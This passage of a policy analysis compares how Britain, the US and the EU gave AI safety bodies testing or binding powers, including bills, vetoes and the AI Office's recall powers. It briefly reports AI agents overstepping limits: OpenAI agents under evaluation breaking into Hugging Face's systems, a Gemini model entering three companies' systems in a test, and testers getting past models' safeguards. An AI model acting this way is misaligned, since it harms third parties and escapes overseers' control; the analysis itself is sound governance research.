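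Under the next government, ministers relied more on two other reasons. They said Britain should regulate most AI at the point of use, with the medical regulator covering AI in hospitals and the financial regulator covering AI in banks. They also worried that rules would become outdated. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the future. In April, he described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform the government's decisions.

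Regulating at the point of use works well when the danger depends on the setting, but badly when the danger comes from the model itself, because a criminal who uses a model to design a weapon has no regulator. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if the institute thought it could seriously help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that sectoral laws gave the government powers to act. The examples were the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and laws that protect against chemical and biological incidents, but neither would stop a company from releasing the model to everyone else.

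The clearest advantage of staying out of regulation was speed. Ministers could set up a research team without an act of Parliament, and the taskforce became an institute in about seven months. By contrast, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers now want to use for AI, entered Parliament in November 2025 and had still not become law more than a year later.

The institute also hired senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, offering salaries of up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service. Some of them might have refused to work for a regulator, but the pay and the chance to study unreleased models probably mattered more, and a regulator could offer both. Of the institute's advantages, companies' cooperation depends most on its lack of powers, because a developer risks less by showing a model to people who cannot ban it.

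### What testing by consent has found

By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarized results from two years of this work. Models completed about a tenth of the cybersecurity tasks that the institute rated as apprentice level in early 2024, and about half by late 2025. The institute's researchers also got around the safeguards of every system they tested, though this was becoming harder. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

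Developers have acted on some of the findings. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, and that some of these had led to fixes. Companies have their own reasons to make such fixes, which are inexpensive and protect their reputations. It's much less clear whether a company would abandon a profitable release if the institute advised it to, and no public case has tested this.

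Consent also affects what the public learns. The institute did not name the five models it had tested when it published its first results in May 2024. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but gave no results and did not say whether the tests had started before the models were released.

### When access was late or refused

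Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let the institute test a model before release, although they had endorsed such testing at Bletchley Park. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was "very difficult to implement". Access then improved, and Anthropic gave the institute its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it that June.

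In August 2025 Time reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in March. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them. Because the commitments were voluntary and loosely worded, nobody could go to court to settle whether Google had broken them.

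The White House, not a company, caused the 17-day interruption of September 2026. Narayan said ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access", both at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. A British law could have forced Google to hand over its model earlier in 2025, but it would have been less useful in September 2026, when a company would have had to defy its own government to obey it. Britain could have fined a company that refused, or kept its product off the British market, but neither penalty would have given the institute the model.

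### The law that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to Rough, that month's King's Speech, which set out the new government's plans, made a similar commitment. In November 2024 Kyle said the law would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

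Keir Starmer's government never introduced the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright. By October 2026, according to Rough, the government had still not legislated on the subject.

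Theories that rely on a pivotal legislator do not easily explain this delay. Labour had a majority of more than 150 seats, so it did not need to bargain for the last few votes. The resistance came while ministers were still deciding what to put before Parliament, which therefore had no bill to weaken or reject. Ignorance explains little of the delay, because experts knew more about frontier models in 2026 than when Labour made its promise. Fear of losing investment and American goodwill fits the timing better, although the evidence for it comes from press reports about private decisions.

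### The clause the Lords added

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules on how essential services, such as hospitals, energy companies and water suppliers, protect their computer systems. Its sponsors did not write it to regulate AI developers, but on 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen it against AI cyberattacks and loss of control, including ways to identify and report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as a risk in which "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

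The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber, added the clause on 26 October. It would not create any duty for an AI company straight away. The process would be:

1. Parliament passes the bill with the clause in it.
2. Ministers consult industry and write regulations, a form of secondary legislation (detailed rules made under the authority of an act).
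3. Under those regulations, ministers can inspect a company, test its systems or require it to test them, if control of an AI agent may have been lost.
4. If the company does not comply, ministers can penalise it.

Ministers might stop after the first step. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough found in October that they had not used that power.

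The condition in the third step matters as much as the powers. It concerns agents that may have escaped control, so it would not obviously cover a model that does exactly what a terrorist asks. The answer to the question a member of Parliament asked about weapons in January might therefore be the same after the bill became law. But "may have been lost" could be read broadly enough to include an agent that briefly ignores an instruction. Alternatively, ministers might need evidence that the agent had reached somebody else's computers. The regulations would have to settle this.

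The government's factsheet on its agentic AI resilience measures describes the clause narrowly, as a response to particular incidents. Telecompaper's summary similarly describes its purpose as understanding how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stopping them from recurring. The Cabinet Office had also said it wanted to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

Smith argues that the clause could reach AI companies anywhere in the world. If a British energy company or data centre uses a foreign model, or a product built on one, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. On this reading, the developer would not need an office in Britain or a contract with the British company. It might not even know the company was using its model if the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its parameters for anyone to download.

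The factsheet describes how the present government intends to use the powers, while Smith considers what the wording would allow a later one to do. Smith's reading is the safer guide to the government's legal authority, because a court would start from the wording and a factsheet cannot bind future ministers. But that authority would not always give the government practical control over foreign companies. Britain could fine an American developer that has staff and customers in London, but it would struggle to collect anything from a Chinese developer that only publishes model weights online. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes the firms behind most of the leading models, which are American or Chinese, as beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach".

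Smith also warns that regulation could deprive Britain of the best models, which is a real risk for a country with no leading general-purpose developer of its own. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier models when those delays occurred, so most of them must have had other causes, such as data protection law or companies' commercial choices. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better, though still rough, guide to the effect stricter AI rules might have.

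Smith's complaint about scrutiny is harder to answer. The government introduced the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial amendments, leaving a week to examine it. As of 5 December 2026 the clause was not law. The Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December, and the House of Commons, where the bill began, would then have to agree to the Lords' changes.

### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

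The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November, more than three weeks after the Lords added the clause. It still concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and listed ten gaps. The table matches each gap with the kind of power probably needed to close it, using the five steps from study to binding rules.

| Gap | Power needed |
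|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Step 5, to set rules |
| Legal access to models | Step 4 |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Step 4 |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Step 5 |
| Evidence of safety before release | Step 5, if release depends on it |
| Compulsory incident reports | Step 4 |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Step 5 |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Step 5 |
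| Liability and compensation | Mainly courts |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Mainly employment law |

The Lords' clause would help with access, checks and perhaps incident reports, but only where control of an agent may have been lost. It falls well short of a general power to stop a model. Such a power matters most before an irreversible release, such as that of an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have copied it, though a company can still switch off a model that runs on its own computers.

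A power to stop a model would also have to cover training and internal use, which the committee listed among the gaps it identified. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were under internal evaluation at the time, so a regulator that could act only when a company put a product on sale could not have helped prevent the incident.

The committee also proposes a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. British workplace law has placed a similar general duty on employers since 1974. Such a duty partly answers the argument from ignorance, because lawmakers do not have to know in advance which precautions a technology needs. The developer must work that out and can be held responsible for getting it wrong. But someone must still decide which precautions are enough, and if courts do so only after an accident, their decision may come too late to prevent the worst harms.

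The committee wants a regulator separate from the institute. It says that voluntary cooperation and access to talented people have made the institute's work possible, and that the government must protect both. The 1969 National Academy of Sciences panel also wanted to keep technology assessment separate from regulation, partly to preserve companies' cooperation.

Separation would not remove the problem entirely. The new regulator would have to either compete with the institute for experts or use the institute's results. If a bad result could lead the regulator to block a model, developers would be wary of the institute even though it could not block the model itself. The government could reduce this danger by separating voluntary research from compulsory tests for the regulator, and by keeping the voluntary results confidential unless they revealed a serious risk. Companies would still have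 to trust officials to keep the two separate.

Other parliamentarians asked for stronger powers that autumn. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that members of the Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examined gaps in protection before and after companies deploy AI. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the committee wanted an oversight body "with teeth" covering the entire AI supply chain.

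### Anticipation or a response to the incidents of 2026

The idea of using the bill for AI came before the summer's incidents. When the Commons first debated the bill, the Conservative MP Oliver Dowden warned about cyberattacks by AI agents. Written evidence published by UK Parliament pointed out that a new kind of AI failure could be recorded as an ordinary computer fault, so nobody would notice when it happened again. It proposed that regulators flag incidents involving machine learning and that the national incident response team pass them to the institute, which would look for patterns and warn other services.

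By early June there was also a stronger proposal, the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which would have allowed ministers to acquire "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models in an emergency. It listed AI systems escaping human oversight as a possible cause of such an emergency. Officials already knew of this danger, as Narayan had told Parliament in March that the institute was researching loss of control.

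Ministers adopted these ideas only after the incidents. In January Narayan was still defending regulation at the point of use. In September the minister reported the summer's cases to Parliament, and six weeks later the government tabled its clause. The incidents seem to have won government support for a proposal on AI agents that others had already made, as the elixir poisonings did for drug licensing. Unlike the poisonings, the incidents killed no one, which suggests that near misses can sometimes be enough to make binding powers possible.

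Besides the incidents, two other changes could have made legislation easier. The White House had just shown that the institute's access could stop overnight, and that alone might have made ministers want legal powers. AI had also moved closer to the centre of government. In January Narayan was a junior minister in the science department, but the October statement came from the Cabinet Office, and a new AI taskforce reported directly to the prime minister. The incidents and these changes happened too close together to separate their effects.

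Some of the evidence from the summer also came from experiments. Public Digital (2026), a consultancy, notes that the institute's own agent was acting in a controlled research setting, and that most commercial models have safeguards designed to prevent what it did. It argues that attackers will use models without such safeguards. The institute was founded to find dangers like this before they reach the public, so its research, as well as accidents, may have contributed to the clause.

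The content of the clause is better evidence of a response. Ministers had known for years that AI could help people make biological weapons, and the institute had tested models for that risk from the start. Yet the new powers ministers sought were over agents that escape control, a failure that had just been in the news, and the clause did not address the January question about weapons.

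## US federal and state attempts to give AI bodies binding powers

Successive drafts of American AI bills show what powers their sponsors sought and what they gave up. In California and New York, sponsors first sought power over dangerous models but ended with requirements that developers publish and report. In Congress, the sponsors of a bill to put the federal AI institute into law had ruled out regulation before they introduced it.

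### A testing institute without a law of its own

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards and does not regulate AI companies. The institute therefore began on step 2, testing by consent, like its British counterpart. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

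The government also claimed a step 4 power for a time, but did not give it to the institute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to direct the Commerce Department to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. He did not need Congress's consent to end the reporting duty because Congress had never voted for it.

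That June, FedScoop recounts, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had never regulated anyone, so it lost no powers when it was renamed.

CAISI kept testing models. It renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed, which lets testers see what a model can do without them. A legal right to test might not have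 secured this much access, but a company can withdraw it at any time.

The center also depended on the executive. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hoped this would bring the center more prominence and money, while critics feared officials would soften its findings to suit the industry. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The center had also changed its name again, to fit Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence".

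### SB 1047 and the division that California dropped

California came closer than Congress to creating a regulator for frontier models. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down.

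The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. The division would have received safety certifications from developers, issued guidance, and advised the attorney general on possible violations. The attorney general could then have asked a court for penalties or an order against a dangerous model. The division would have been roughly at step 4, with step 5 left to the attorney general and the courts.

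In August 2024 the State Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with major amendments.

| Before August 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|
| A new Frontier Model Division | No division; a nine-member board in an existing state agency |
| Perjury charges for false safety statements | Civil liability |
| Developers give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers take "reasonable care" |
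| Attorney general can seek penalties before any harm | Penalties only after harm or when a threat is imminent |

Several of these changes followed a letter that Anthropic sent in July. The company argued that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to dictate methods, and that the field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement". Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments".

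Anthropic's argument is a better reason to limit penalties than to abolish the division. If nobody knows which precautions work, a prosecutor who punishes a company before any harm occurs may punish it for a sensible choice. But a division that collected safety reports from every large developer would have been a good way for the state to find out which precautions work. Anthropic did worry that state agencies would be wrong about this, and the appropriations committee may also have wanted to save money.

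Both sides lobbied hard. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said it wanted federal policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws". Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported the bill, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic decided after the amendments that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The companies with the most to lose were divided, and the beneficiaries were better organised than Olson's theory predicts.

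The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could create "a false sense of security". He expressly rejected the idea of waiting for a catastrophe, and accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

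Newsom's stated reason for the veto was doubt about what to require. He called for more study, though a governor who thought the bill too narrow could also have asked legislators to widen it. He also mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Their presence gave him an economic reason to listen to the bill's opponents, even if his stated objection was sincere.

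### SB 53 and what a company must disclose

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. The large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

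Under SB 53, California can compel information and punish a company that withholds it, but no official can refuse permission for a model's release. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, whereas a developer that publishes weak precautions and follows them has probably complied with SB 53.

An independent auditor might have exposed that weakness. The July 2025 draft would have required large developers to hire one every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. Cost and industry resistance are likelier reasons for the removal than ignorance about AI, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules without knowing which rules are best. The drafts do not record who asked for the change. Anthropic endorsed the final bill, which largely required what Anthropic and its main competitors had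 already promised to do.

### The RAISE Act and New York's new office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It went further than California's SB 53 by forbidding a large developer to release a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble the California law.

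| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| New state office | No | Yes | No |

Hochul gave uniformity as her reason, saying the law was "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Uniformity explains why New York copied California's terms, but not why the two states settled on the weaker law, since California could have raised its penalties to New York's level instead.

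The industry had also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised more than $100 million. In November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the act, it announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the State Assembly, who was running for Congress. The timing suggests pressure on New York's politicians, but does not show that the campaign changed Hochul's mind. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

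Yet the amendments also created an office for AI in the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers, to apply the law from January 2027. The office will collect companies' reports, publish its own report each year and have the power to write regulations. That puts it partly on step 5, although its rules will mostly concern disclosure. Opponents who only wanted to weaken the law had no obvious reason to ask for a permanent regulator.

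### What Congress proposed in June 2026

The federal bill that advanced furthest was H.R. 9363, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with members of both parties on 18 June 2026. An early draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, would have written CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers could have signed voluntary testing agreements with the center, but its director would have had no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

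The same words appear in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text dated 22 June. The replacement dropped the center's duty to publish standards and guidelines. It also dropped a clause that denied new regulatory authority to every federal, state, local or tribal agency, but this changed little because the bill granted no such authority.

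Both texts would also bar any government in the United States from using information that a developer gave the center "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information". If the center tested a model and learned from the developer's data that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the center could warn the National Security Council, but a state regulator might be unable to use the data against the company. This restriction would encourage developers to be candid, but it could also limit what other regulators did with evidence from the federal testing program.

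The committee voted 29 to 0 on 25 June to approve the bill, which would keep the center on step 2. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that even the center's budget was contentious enough for the committee to postpone the question. Obernolte called the proposed $20 million a year "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill".

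These drafts give Moe's theory little support because they contained no binding powers for the sponsors to bargain away. The sponsors may have left such powers out because they expected them to fail, but Obernolte was seeking stronger rules in another bill at the same time.

That bill was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes duties much like California's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks covering risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. At that maximum, a year of violations could cost the smallest company covered 73% of its annual revenue, but would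 cost a company with $50 billion in revenue less than 1%.

The draft also included the audits that California had dropped. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI would certify independent organisations, and each large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it, then report to CAISI. This would give CAISI binding power over auditors and, through them, step 4 access to developers. CAISI's own standards would remain voluntary, and the audits would not give it a veto over releases. Because developers would choose and presumably pay their auditors, the rigour of the audits would depend largely on how strictly CAISI certified the auditors.

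In return, the draft would preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The objection is strongest if Congress would not tighten the federal rules as AI changed. But states could legislate again after the three-year limit, and none of the three states' laws would have to end without a federal substitute. An earlier attempt at preemption, a proposed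 ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, came with no federal safety standard to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

### Executive action and the midterm elections

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to cooperate voluntarily with federal security tests and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Companies could submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

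In the same month as the order, the administration used its binding power under existing law to license exports, although it refused to license releases at home. Mills reports that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. According to Mills, this was the first time the government had applied export controls directly to a model's weights.

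The summer's incidents with AI agents led to another voluntary agreement. ABC News reports that in September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" but did not explain how the government would check on them. House Speaker Mike Johnson also preferred self-regulation and said that a moratorium would make the country "lose our edge to China" (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to act immediately. But most members were about to leave to campaign, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of a law before the election essentially gone.

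Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, changed course more clearly. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored a bill to put CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. On 7 October she proposed that NIST set safety standards for frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under her proposal, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, auditors would confirm compliance, and developers would have to report serious incidents.

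This would put the federal government on at least step 4, and on step 5 if it could punish a developer for missing the standards. Cantwell left enforcement for later negotiations, though an aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Her shift is useful evidence because we can compare the same senator's position before and after the incidents. But her framework had no legislative text, so it committed her to little, and she was then in the Senate minority.

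The November elections changed that by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, though *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that had opposed SB 1047, responded by asking the new Congress for federal safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

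Any bill still needs either the president's support or enough votes to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. A bill's passage is therefore more likely to depend on Trump than on any one Democrat. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that Trump could veto strict AI rules and sees an opening for light ones. The obvious concession to offer him is preemption of state AI laws, which the White House has proposed. In exchange, Democrats might get the audits in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, but they would probably struggle to get a power to stop a model.

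### Opposition, doubt and the wish for one national rule

Each explanation for these changes predicts the loss of different powers. Legislators who are genuinely unsure what to require would drop the power to judge which models are safe, but keep audits and reports they could learn from. Organised opponents would attack whatever is costly, including audits and large penalties. People who mainly want one national rule would accept federal powers that they oppose in the states.

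Doubt explains the broadest change fairly well: California and New York both gave up a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm but kept duties to disclose. Casper and colleagues recommend roughly this order, with process rules first. Newsom's veto message also fits the explanation from doubt.

Legislators' limited knowledge of AI doesn't explain why California removed its audits or why New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation by 90%, since neither change required legislators to know less than before. Organised opposition fits better, because the companies had clear reasons to want both changes. New York's wish to match California is a serious alternative explanation for its cut, but California had set its own terms after a long fight with the industry.

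Some supporters of a single national rule sincerely want one. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would impose audits that no company faces under SB 53, so its sponsors were not using preemption merely to get rid of regulation. The 2025 moratorium included no federal requirements to replace state ones, and the White House's 2026 framework, as AGORA summarises it, combined preemption with a refusal to create new regulatory bodies. One test of a company that calls for a federal law in place of state laws is whether it supports a federal law of equal strength.

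At the federal level, the main obstacle in 2026 was that the president and the House leadership openly preferred voluntary cooperation. Johnson's argument about China would count against slowing AI even if everyone agreed on the danger, so it does not depend on doubt about what to require. The argument may also suit the companies, but a politician can believe it without being lobbied.

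## The EU AI Office, which can inspect and fine

The European Union's AI Act grants the kind of power that California and New York removed from their bills. The European Commission, the EU's executive, acts through its AI Office and can require a company to take a general-purpose AI model off the European market, and can fine a company that refuses. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so it was not a response to the incidents of 2026. China already had binding rules on AI by then, but the AI Office is the clearest case in Europe and North America of an anticipatory AI body on step 5.

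### Precaution and product safety

Since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, EU treaties have said that environmental policy should rest on the precautionary principle, and EU courts have extended the principle to public health. In 2002 one of these courts upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed that might have made human infections harder to treat. Pfizer, its manufacturer, objected that nobody had proved the danger. The court held that the authorities could act before harm occurred, but only with a scientific assessment and not on a purely hypothetical risk. Commission guidance from 2000 adds that officials should keep precautionary measures proportionate and review them as the science improves. Such measures resemble the temporary rule that did well in the worked example on waiting.

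The principle helps explain why regulating under uncertainty seems normal in Brussels, but it only weakly explains the AI Office's powers. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, although their effects were among the hardest to predict. The act also rests mainly on a different legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for its single market.

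The act owes more to product safety law. Since 1985 the EU has regulated goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices in much the same way:

1. Legislators set general safety requirements.
2. Standards organisations work out the technical details.
3. The law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standards meets the requirements.
4. For some riskier products, an independent body checks this before sale.
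5. Public authorities can have a dangerous product withdrawn or recalled.

The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature in a machine. European legislators therefore did not have to decide from scratch whether an authority should be able to recall a product. General-purpose models fit the method less well because they have no single intended use to write a standard for. Even so, the powers to withdraw and recall them come from the same tradition.

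### From a request for documents to a recall

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

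These duties applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since then it has had the following powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
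| 92 | Evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code | The documents are inadequate, or there may be a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk | To require risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious concern |
| 93 | Require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
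| 101 | Fine a provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The first power reaches step 4 and the last three reach step 5. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it demands anything, and *Article 93* allows the same before it requires a measure. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk during that second dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Google's critics in Britain could not enforce a voluntary promise of this kind.

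The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a violation. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million maximum applies, so smaller firms can be fined a larger share of their turnover, such as 15% for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can impose these fines for withholding a document or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking a safety duty.

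However, providers can release a model without the office's permission, so it may not investigate until afterwards. That may be too late for an open-weight model. In 1938, American drug makers at least had to apply and wait 60 days before selling a new drug.

The office is also part of the Commission. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to the office. The commissioners who would approve a large fine on an American company also manage the EU's trade relations with the United States. Soares reports that when the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office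 has much authority but little insulation, in the terms David Lewis used for American agencies.

### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal demands on 24 August 2026. It required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. It also sent more than 30 companies questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some providers had not received a request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that does not reply gets a second request and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

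Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so this account comes from the companies' side, but it suggests that the office worked much like an advisory institute for its first year.

The summer's incidents gave the office an early test. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular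 incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

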